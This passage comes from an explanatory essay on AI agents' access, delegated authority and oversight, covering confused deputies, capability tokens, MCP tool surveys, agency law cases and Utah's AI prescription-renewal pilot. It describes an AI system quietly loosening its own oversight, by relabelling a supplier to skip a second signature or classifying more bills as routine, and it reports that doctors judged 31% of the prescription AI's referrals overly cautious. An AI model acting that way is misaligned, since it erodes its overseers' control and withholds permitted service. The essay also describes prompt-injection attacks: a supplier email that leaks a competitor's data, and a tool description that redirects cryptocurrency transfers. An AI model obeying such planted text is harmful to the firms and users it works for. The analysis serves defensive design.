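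According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and the company, and could not indicate which one it was using. He says the code was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler access to the folder. Checking for the billing file by name would not have solved the problem, because the folder held other sensitive files and some users had a legitimate reason to write there.

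The invoice system could make the same mistake. Suppose suppliers can email it to request their account statements. One supplier, whose account number is 2270, requests the statement for account 2207, which belongs to a competitor. The system looks up the number with its own login, which covers every supplier, and sends the competitor's prices. The supplier has no access to the ledger, but it gets the prices through the system's access.

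*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the request causes the deputy to use the privilege. The leaked statement meets all four. So does every ordinary payment to a supplier, because the supplier has no right to release the company's money, the invoice system does, and the supplier's bill causes the system to pay. The definition also needs to specify whose instruction the system is carrying out. The system follows the company's instruction when it pays a valid bill, using the bill as evidence, but it treats an outsider's message as an instruction when it sends the competitor's statement.

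That distinction is harder to maintain for a language model than for Hardy's compiler, because the company's instructions and the supplier's email both reach the model as text. A model might detect that account 2207 belongs to someone else, which the compiler could not have done, but it might also accept a supplier's claim to have bought the competitor.

### A second meaning of "capability"

Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities". In this literature, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The idea goes back to Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). This sense of the word has nothing to do with skill, so even a trivial program can hold a capability for a bank account. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by software engineers, advises readers to focus on the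 ideas behind the word and not be misled by it.

With tokens, the company would have given the compiler one for its statistics file, and the user would have given it another for the debugging file. A user without a token for the billing file could not have given it one. Similarly, when supplier 2270 logs in to ask for a statement, the company's website could give the invoice system a token that opens only account 2270. Typing a different number would then have no effect, unless the system also had a general login.

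The usual alternative is a list attached to each resource that shows who may use it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control through such lists is fundamentally different from capabilities of this kind. Hardy argued that lists would not have solved the compiler's problem, because the compiler did have permission to write to the folder. It lacked information about whose permission to use for each file.

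### Why rights should shrink when passed on

Tokens make it easier to follow the principle of least privilege, which limits a program to the privileges it needs and is one of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Miller and Shapiro point out that the principle could mean least permission or least authority, which are very different. In the shared notes file example, the invoice system might have exactly the permissions it needs and still be able to change every supplier's bank details.

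They illustrate the principle with two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. The command "cp" receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With "cat", the user's command program can open the two files first and pass them to "cat". Both methods produce the same copy, but "cat" needs access to only those two files. In practice, "cat" also runs with all the user's permissions, although it doesn't need them to make the copy.

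Many tool servers also have more access than they need. According to Bühler and colleagues, they often run on the user's computer and inherit the agent program's access to it. A server installed to look up maps may therefore be able to read private files.

When one program passes a right to another, the second should receive the same right or a weaker one. *Early Capability Architectures* describes such an operation in Dennis and Van Horn's design, which copied a capability to a subordinate process with specified access rights. Suppose a finance director can release up to $50,000 to anyone. She lets the invoice system pay existing suppliers up to $10,000, and the invoice system lets a currency agent pay one supplier $4,180. If rights can only shrink, the director knows that nobody further down the chain can use her grant to pay more than $10,000. If rights could grow, she would have to inspect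 every agent in the chain to know how much she might lose.

The chain is more complicated when an agent has rights from several sources. The currency agent might also work for the treasury department, which lets it move a million dollars between accounts. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) treats an action as valid only if it falls within the rights of the original request, so the agent's treasury access does not count while it is handling the supplier's $4,180. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly lets an agent do only what everyone above it in the chain could do. Under that rule, the company has to begin the chain with the director. If the chain began with the supplier who sent the bill, the invoice system could not make any payments, because the supplier has no right to make them.

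Reducing a system's access rights limits the damage a mistake can do, but does not prevent misuse of the access that remains. Bühler and colleagues tested a system that confines each tool server to approved files and network addresses. It stopped all nine test attacks that needed access beyond those limits. It did not stop an attack in which the description of a server for telling the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The model would make the transfers through another server that had permission to make them, so neither server exceeded its limits. Preventing this requires a check on the recipient, perhaps by a person.

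### Measuring reach

These distinctions show which routes are open but do not measure how much a system can do through them. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005, which they called *empowerment*. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is what it observes afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, in bits. Mutual information measures how much someone could learn about the action from the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it tends to do.

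If every action has a reliable result, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of results the agent can tell apart. Suppose the invoice system can mark a bill as paid, held, queried or rejected, and later reads the mark in the ledger. These four results give it 2 bits of empowerment. If the ledger shows held and queried bills identically, the system can distinguish only three results, and its empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If a clerk ignores the system and chooses the marks, it falls to zero. With two bills, 16 combinations are possible, which gives 4 bits, so a comparison must also fix how many actions the system can take.

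Empowerment can show whether a restriction has reduced a system's options. If the company removes the system's choices "paid" and "rejected", its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. The measure also covers unreliable interfaces. A two-position switch gives 1 bit if it always works, but only about half a bit if it does the opposite of what the agent intended 11% of the time.

However, empowerment does not measure importance. A system that chooses among 1,024 background pictures for an office screen has 10 bits of empowerment, while a system with one switch that shuts down a power station has 1. Ranking the power station higher would require a measure of how much each outcome matters, which the formula leaves out. Empowerment also excludes effects that the agent never observes. If the invoice system sent payments but received no confirmations and never saw the ledger again, those payments would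 add nothing to its empowerment, even though the suppliers had been paid.

### The interfaces agents have now

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from AISI and the University of Oxford, is the largest study of published agent tools. It covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into *perception* tools, which read data, *reasoning* tools, such as calculators and planners, and *action* tools, which change something outside the agent, whether by writing or executing. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

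| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, caused most of the increase. Servers that offered such tools went from 41% to 50% of downloads. General-purpose tools are difficult to govern by listing permitted tools, since the same browser tool can be used to read the news or empty a bank account.

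The 65% figure is estimated from downloads, so action may make up a different share of what agents actually do. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers, and a server may be used many times after it is installed, or never. Stein also counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with twenty action tools and one perception tool would add twenty times as much to the action total as to the perception total, even if agents only used it to read. The sample also lacks private tools and is skewed towards software developers. The upward trend is probably more reliable than the level, because Stein used the same method for every month.

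Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools. Most action tools supported occupations where mistakes have moderate consequences, such as computer administration. Finance was an exception. The number of public servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, by contrast, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

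Extra interfaces can also raise a model's measured performance. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested models that operate a computer through its screen, and found that adding MCP tools made most of them more accurate and reduced the steps they needed. It attributes this partly to the fact that a tool can make a task easier. Even tools that aren't directly useful may help a model rule out wrong approaches.

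Bühler and colleagues looked at what tool servers need from the computer they run on. They used language models to read the code of 296 popular MCP servers and list the access each one required, in five classes:

| Class of access | What it includes | Servers that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Outgoing and incoming connections, Bluetooth | 83.1% for outgoing connections |
| System | Environment variables (settings that may contain secret keys), running commands, controlling other programs | 79.6% for reading environment variables; few for running commands |
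| Files | Reading, writing and deleting | 74.1% for reading, 49.3% for writing |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture | Few |
| Other | Location, notifications, clipboard | Few |

The lists appear fairly accurate. They matched 96.5% of the entries that two of the researchers made by hand for 48 servers. Bühler and colleagues also report that the servers' developers judged 80.9% of the lists correct, but that figure represents 17 of only 21 clear verdicts from the 96 projects they contacted.

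Nearly half of these servers can write files, but few need to run commands, the broadest kind of access. Bühler and colleagues counted each server once, regardless of how many people had installed it, so their result is compatible with Stein's finding that general-purpose action tools are popular.

Agents may next gain access to physical devices. Zhu and Cai report that in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a hardware standard that would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. They conclude from their review of the field that the evidence is better for the growth of interfaces than for agents' ability to finish tasks reliably, recover from errors or stay within their authorisation. They selected representative studies, so this conclusion is a judgement rather than a measured trend.

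The five classes describe what a server needs on its own computer, which can reveal little about its effects elsewhere. A server that reports the weather and one that pays suppliers may both need only an outgoing connection and a secret key. To tell them apart, a company has to find out which service the key gives access to and what that service allows the key's holder to do.

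## What does delegated authority add to access?

An invoice system with a working bank login can pay a supplier even if nobody at the company wanted the payment, or if the person who wanted it had no right to spend the money. An act can lack any one of three things while having the other two: the system's ability to perform it, authorisation from the system's principal (the person or organisation it acts for), and the principal's right to give that authorisation.

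| Situation | System can pay | Principal authorised the payment | Principal was entitled to authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finance director lets the system pay routine bills, and it pays one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The director authorises a payment while the bank link is down | No | Yes | Yes |
| The system pays a bill that the director told it to hold | Yes | No | Yes |
| A clerk without spending rights tells the system to pay a friend | Yes | Yes | No |

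The bank's records could look the same in every case except the second, but the remedies differ. When the system pays a bill it should have held, the company has to find out why the system ignored the instruction. In the clerk's case, making the system more obedient would not have prevented the payment.

### Authority that changes during a task

A manager usually delegates authority before the system acts, and circumstances may change in between. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a design for this problem that distinguishes what a system is capable of, what is technically feasible now, what authority the system has now, and whether a particular request may go ahead. The principal sets the system's maximum authority, and its current authority can be lower.

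In this design, authority depends on evidence that the system can be trusted with it. Shajari separates whether the evidence is still valid from whether it applies to the present situation. Suppose the company tested its invoice system on bills in dollars and then bought a Polish subsidiary. The test results are still valid, but they do not cover bills in złoty. The system might therefore lose the authority to pay those bills and be allowed only to recommend payment, although its model, login and ceiling have not changed. New tests could restore its authority to pay.

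A request can also fail when it is within the system's general authority. In Shajari's example, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but an order for $8,000 also needs clearance from the compliance department. The agent must wait for the clearance and may not place the order if the department withdraws it. The $10,000 limit stays the same. If the account runs out of money, the order cannot go through, but the agent's authority is still unchanged.

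A program may also carry out a delayed order after the authority behind it has shrunk. To prevent this, Shajari's design numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the agent obtained approval under version 41 and version 42 is now in force, a final check rejects the order.

Shajari built a prototype that rejected such outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. It did not include the check for withdrawn clearances, and he tested it only on trading. The design works only if someone detects the relevant change. It takes the principal's ceiling as given, so it would not by itself catch the clerk who pays a friend. The policy applied beneath the ceiling can include the money owner's requirements, but only if someone writes them in.

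### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

The law of agency has long dealt with people who act for others and exceed their instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, distinguishes several ways in which an agent's act can bind a principal. An agent has *actual authority* if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal communicated, that the principal wants the act done. An agent has *apparent authority* if the principal led an outsider to believe that the agent was authorized. *Ratification* happens when the principal approves an act afterwards.

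Suppose a company's purchasing clerk has ordered furniture from the same shop for years. The director privately tells the clerk to stop, but the clerk orders 40 more chairs. The clerk no longer has actual authority, but the shop can rely on the clerk's apparent authority because nobody told it about the change. If a stranger had ordered the chairs in the company's name, the company would not have to pay. But if the director learned what had happened and kept the chairs, she would probably have ratified the order.

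These rules do not fit software exactly. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. Actual authority is especially hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Apparent authority is easier to adapt because a court can examine what the company led its supplier to expect without attributing beliefs to the software.

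Under the Restatement, a principal is not bound by a ratification if she did not know the important facts and did not realise this. But a director who approves a system's past orders in bulk, knowing that she has not read them, may well be bound.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an older precedent in Roman law. Slaves had no legal personality but could trade with a fund their master had granted them. The master was fully liable for transactions he ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for other transactions connected with it. Under a similar rule, a company that gave its invoice system a fund of $50,000 could not lose more than that on payments it had not ordered. But any larger loss would fall on the supplier, who usually knows less about the system than the company does.

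AI is legally property, so an injured person cannot sue the system itself. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the system's independence can also protect the people behind it from liability. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave only a general instruction, and the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses. They propose that courts examine the system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of human fault.

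### The chatbot that promised a refund

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for a promise it had not approved. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

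The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

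The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, although people often cite it as an example of apparent authority. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and had not taken it. A company with better chatbot safeguards might therefore have a stronger defence on otherwise identical facts, but those safeguards would be a weak answer to a claim based on apparent authority. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

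### When the user consents and the platform objects

Air Canada was plainly entitled to offer refunds, but in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the principal's right to authorise the act is in doubt. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders, which users want it to do despite Amazon's opposition.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to evade technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising.

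On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. She relied on an earlier case in which the company Power Ventures had its users' permission to collect their Facebook data but broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), an agent's access may be unlawful even with the user's permission. A user who gives the agent a password cannot consent on Amazon's behalf.

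The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August without deciding whose consent should prevail. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges concluded that users were accessing Amazon's computers through their own. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so Perplexity had probably not accessed anything. The judges also feared that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. They limited their decision to "access" under the computer-fraud laws and to the facts before them. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

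A customer who sends an agent to Amazon may therefore still be breaking a contract. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, notes in accompanying comments that the reasoning leaves users exposed to claims by Amazon. He also expects courts to look more closely at how software providers help their users, since a provider that does too much could become the legally relevant actor.

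Amazon then relied more on contract law and technical barriers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Muse users saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to, but the block works whether or not a court would enforce those conditions.

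*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), the judge removed parts of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The judge found these claims plausible enough to continue but did not decide whether Perplexity broke the law. The type of device could matter if the mobile assistant connects through Perplexity's servers, because the August decision depended on users connecting from their own computers.

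### Formal and real authority

An adviser with no right to decide can still determine what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right to decide *formal* authority and effective control over decisions *real* authority. Formal authority is close to delegated authority as defined earlier, while real authority is a kind of influence.

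In their model, a principal and an agent choose among projects whose value neither knows at first. The principal finds out with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal chooses the project she prefers. An uninformed one does not choose at random, because some projects are disastrous, so she accepts the agent's proposal if the agent is informed. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

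(1 − E)e

Suppose the finance director studies 20% of bills closely enough to form her own view, and the invoice system has a well-founded recommendation for 90%. If the two are independent, the system effectively decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of bills, even though the director signs every payment.

Signing without checking can be rational. Let B be the director's benefit from a good decision, and α the probability that the system's preferred option is also good for her. The benefit of becoming informed herself is then

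B(1 − eα)

If α is 0.9, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces this benefit from 0.55B to 0.19B. A better adviser gives its supervisor less reason to check, so improving the adviser can turn a real review into a formality without anyone deciding to delegate more.

This calculation assumes that the director knows α. If she estimates it from two years of ordinary bills, her estimate may be much too high for a fraudulent bill written to exploit the system. Aghion and Tirole also argue that giving an agent formal authority can encourage the agent to gather more information, but this part of their model probably does not carry over to AI, because an invoice system's effort depends mainly on its design and computing budget.

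### When human review is more than a signature

Seungho Lee and Changbin Lee of Korea Trade Network study the same problem in "dataspaces", networks in which organisations share data under negotiated rules. Their paper, *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026), proposes letting AI agents draft these rules but never publish them. They define the author of a rule as whoever makes it binding, not whoever wrote the text. Software can prevent an agent from publishing a rule, but not from influencing the person who approves its draft. When reviewers have many drafts and limited attention, approval "degrades toward ratification", by which they mean rubber-stamping, not the legal doctrine.

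The important change may also be hard to see. Suppose the company requires a second signature for payments to new suppliers, and the invoice system proposes relabeling one supplier as "established". The proposal looks like a correction to a record, and the text of the rule stays the same, but once a clerk approves it, payments to that supplier no longer need a second signature.

Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement, of which 75 changed what the agreement allowed or required. Six of these only reclassified a field, for example from protected to public. An automatic filter that looked for relaxed rules missed all six. It missed 33 of the other 69 when the researchers applied its conditions literally, and none when they read the conditions as covering any relaxation. Treating every reclassification as a change to the rules would send all six to a reviewer, but this requires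 a registry that Lee and Lee have not yet built. The experiment did not measure how many of the edits a person would have noticed.

For a review to change decisions, the reviewer needs some information from outside the system. A director who sees the original bill and the ledger can notice an error that the system's summary leaves out. She also needs enough time. If 400 payments arrive in an hour, she has nine seconds for each. She must also be able to refuse a payment without stopping the whole business, because a reviewer who can only approve everything or shut down the system will usually approve.

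Several of Lee and Lee's safeguards address these conditions. Reviewers see what has changed since the last approved version, and two people examine any change that might relax a rule. Each person may handle only a limited number of such changes in a period, and the length of the queue is public. Each approval applies to one exact draft, so nobody can alter the text afterwards. Lee and Lee estimate that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations.

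A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 10 of 1,000 bills are wrong, a careful reviewer who catches nine of them still approves 99.1%, while someone who approves every bill without reading it approves 100%. A company can learn more by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches, provided it stops any missed ones from going through.

### Autonomy as a design choice

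A company can give the same system more or less autonomy without changing its capability. Research on driver assistance has long distinguished autonomy from capability. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch et al., 2012) separates ability, authority, control (influencing what happens) and responsibility (having to answer for the result). A car may be able and permitted to steer while the driver is still steering.

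They also distinguish the authority to control from the authority to change who is in control. In the invoice example, paying routine bills requires the first, and deciding which bills are routine requires the second. A system with both could reduce its own supervision by classifying more bills as routine.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat this as a deliberate choice, separate from the agent's capability. Their five levels describe the user's role:

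| Level | User's role | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk directs the work and asks the system for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the system divide the bills and can take over each other's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The system leads and asks the clerk for advice or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The system works alone but asks about risky or specified cases |
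| 5 | Observer | The clerk can watch the system and stop it, but takes no part in the work |

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate could show how a developer intended people to use an agent, but not how they actually use it. If a clerk approves every request at level 4 without reading it, the records make it look as though a person made the decisions.

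### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence on actual use, drawn from sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API.

In Claude Code, the median turn (the time the agent works before it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Growing trust and more ambitious tasks could also explain the rise.

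Experienced users approved fewer steps in advance but intervened more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Newer users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

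These figures suggest that many users move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. They do not show that individuals become more trusting with practice, since people who dislike the agent may stop using it before their 750th session. A higher rate of interruption also does not prove that experienced users notice most mistakes.

Anthropic estimated that 80% of the tool calls through the public interface came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. It used its own models to classify the calls from limited context, and the classifications did not show whether the human read anything before approving. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, where people can usually test and reverse a change.

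Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. If a company can identify such actions beforehand, it can have its reviewers focus on them and let the system do most of its other work unattended. However, a series of reversible steps can still lead to an irreversible loss.

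## How do laws and institutions decide what an AI system may do?

A company that decides how much autonomy to give an AI system works within rules that other people wrote. The invoice example showed that institutional permission differs from institutional power, since a payment can take effect even when the bank's terms forbid it. Conversely, a system's message to a pharmacy has no legal effect unless it meets the conditions for a prescription, even if nobody forbade the system to send it.

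### Liberties and powers

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished liberties, which he called privileges, from powers in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). A person has a *liberty* to do something if she has no duty to refrain from it. She has a *power* if her act can change someone's legal position. Anyone may walk past a house that is for sale, and doing so changes no one's legal position. But if the owner offers the house to a buyer for $300,000, the buyer gains the power to create a contract by accepting. The contract would oblige the owner to hand over the house and the buyer to pay.

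Someone without a liberty to act has a duty not to, and may face a penalty if she does. If she lacks a power, she has what Hohfeld called a *disability*, and her attempts to exercise that power don't change the legal position.

Whether a limit on an AI system is a prohibition or a disability affects who has to enforce it. A prohibition requires somebody who can detect the breach and punish it. A disability relies on the people who would otherwise honour the act, such as a pharmacist who refuses to fill an invalid prescription. It fails if the pharmacist can't tell that the prescription is invalid, and it doesn't prevent harms that don't depend on anyone recognising the act, such as the deletion of files.

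Hohfeld also treated liberties and duties as relations between two parties, so a company can be free to do something as far as its regulator is concerned and still owe its customers a duty not to do it.

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot expressed institutional power in logic in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). They built on the philosopher John Searle's idea that institutions rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In simplified form, their account says that an agent x has a power when

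Eₓ A ⇒ₛ Eₓ F

Here Eₓ A means that x brings about A, and the arrow means "counts, in institution s, as". Let x be a doctor, A the arrival of a signed renewal at a pharmacy, F the existence of a valid prescription, and s Utah's law on prescribing. The formula then means that the doctor's sending a signed renewal counts in Utah law as her creating a valid prescription. It holds only while she is a licensed prescriber. It does not imply that she was permitted to send the renewal, which would need a separate statement.

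Herzig, Lorini and Troquard's *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* distinguishes what an action causes from what it counts as under an institution's rules. A message to a pharmacy causes text to appear on a screen regardless of the law, but whether it counts as a prescription depends on the sender's role. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* separates rules that classify something, such as "bikes count as vehicles", from rules that create something new, such as the rule that raising a hand at an auction makes a bid. A legislature could classify a chatbot as a healthcare provider without giving its messages the effect of prescriptions.

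Physical ability, permission and institutional power can each occur without the other two:

- **Ability alone.** A program with a stolen login can send a renewal to a pharmacy, although nobody has permitted it and the renewal is invalid.
- **Permission alone.** A clinic has approved an AI system for drafting renewals, but nobody has connected it to the patient records, and its drafts would not count as prescriptions anyway.
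- **Power alone.** A clinic has told a doctor to stop renewing prescriptions and has closed her account. She has neither the clinic's permission nor the means to send one, but she keeps the power for as long as she has her licence.

### Is capability constant while permission varies?

In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) apply the difference between ability and permission to robots. ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance) is a proposal from the company Wybe Labs that has not yet been peer reviewed. The company also devised two of the three assessment schemes that ARC combines. Eide and Holt define capability as a property of the system, and permission as a relation that depends on where the robot works, whom it serves, which regulations apply and who supervises it.

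Under one proposed scheme, a permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site. For example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home would start under supervision. To work more independently, it would need at least 400 supervised hours at that site, with an average of no more than one human intervention per 400 hours. It would also have to follow its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved near-misses or injuries.

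Eide and Holt describe these figures as untested proposals. Meeting the limit on interventions is fairly weak evidence by itself. If a robot needed one intervention per 100 hours on average, four times the limit, and interventions occurred independently, it would still have about a 9% chance of needing no more than one in 400 hours.

Eide and Holt summarise their argument as "Capability is invariant; authorization is context-dependent." Their own evidence casts doubt on the claim that capability is invariant. They cite a Google DeepMind test in which every major model of 2025 broke safety constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to reason about a particular robot's body, physics and images together. The models also understood physical danger better from text than from video. Eide and Holt do not accept good performance in a care home as evidence that a robot is ready for a private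 house. If capability were constant across settings, 400 good hours in the care home should be strong evidence of how the robot would perform in the house. They also say that a robot that learns on site is "genuinely different" after a month.

One could defend the claim by defining capability for a fully specified task, but that would make the claim nearly true by definition. Working in a warehouse corridor and working in a corridor full of frail residents would be different tasks, and a robot's capability on each might stay the same wherever anyone tested it. A care home would still not know whether the robot can cope with its own corridor.

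What a robot can do changes only if the robot or its surroundings change, whereas an official can change its permissions by signing a document. In practice, a robot's permissions should still change with its capabilities. Eide and Holt's scheme, for example, automatically reduces a robot's autonomy if its performance gets worse.

### Who prescribes when an AI renews a prescription?

In Utah, an AI system from a company called Doctronic handles prescription renewals only, according to state documents. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the system confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about the patient's medical history. It then recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. This is more limited than Fortune (2026) suggested in January, when it reported that the system was prescribing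 medication with "no doctor required".

In the first phase of the pilot, a licensed doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026). In the second, a doctor would review each renewal soon after the system issued it, and in the third, doctors would check only random samples. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that doctors still had to approve every renewal.

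The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, the company, the AI office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing all signed it in October 2025. It combines several kinds of rule:

| What the agreement provides | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Doctronic may use its AI to authorise renewals to a pharmacist | Permission, and apparently power |
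| The Division will not act against this use of AI as unlawful conduct | A promise not to enforce a prohibition |
| The AI meets certain duties of telehealth providers if it follows agreed procedures | Classification |
| The Division will not discipline doctors just for being the named prescriber on these renewals | Protection for the person whose name gives the renewal its standing |

The promise not to enforce gives Doctronic something close to what Hohfeld called a liberty, but only in relation to the Division. The agreement does not change federal law or take away any legal remedy from a patient whom the AI harms.

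The documents differ on whether the AI itself has the power to prescribe. The agreement's clause on authorising renewals suggests that either the AI or the company does. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (January 2026) said the AI could "legally participate in medical decision-making". However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription goes out under the licence of a doctor, who is the prescriber of record. It adds that a doctor approves each renewal, either directly or through a protocol doctors have set for the AI.

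During the first phase, a renewal counts as a doctor's prescription because a doctor approved it. In later phases, a renewal could reach the pharmacy under a doctor's name before any doctor had read it. Jones and Sergot's formula would then need a different agent on each side, because the software would send the renewal but it would count as the doctor's prescription, much as a bank can treat an unauthorised order as the company's own.

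Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that no software holds a medical licence, and that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The AI office replies in its answers to the public that patients can still sue for malpractice, and that companies must have insurance covering AI or insure themselves. It also says the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement. The standards may be unchanged on paper, but the Division has promised not to enforce some of them against a doctor who lends her name to renewals without dealing with the patient. Such a doctor has less reason to check what the software sends.

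### What the doctors' reviews found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of them accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

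At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would accept about 655, and both doctors would question about 22. Those 22 matter most for the later phases, because nobody would stop them before they reached a pharmacy. The figures come from Doctronic's own doctors and a small sample, and the state has begun an independent review.

Agreement between doctor and software also doesn't show that patients did well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit either. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

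### Objecting without the power to stop it

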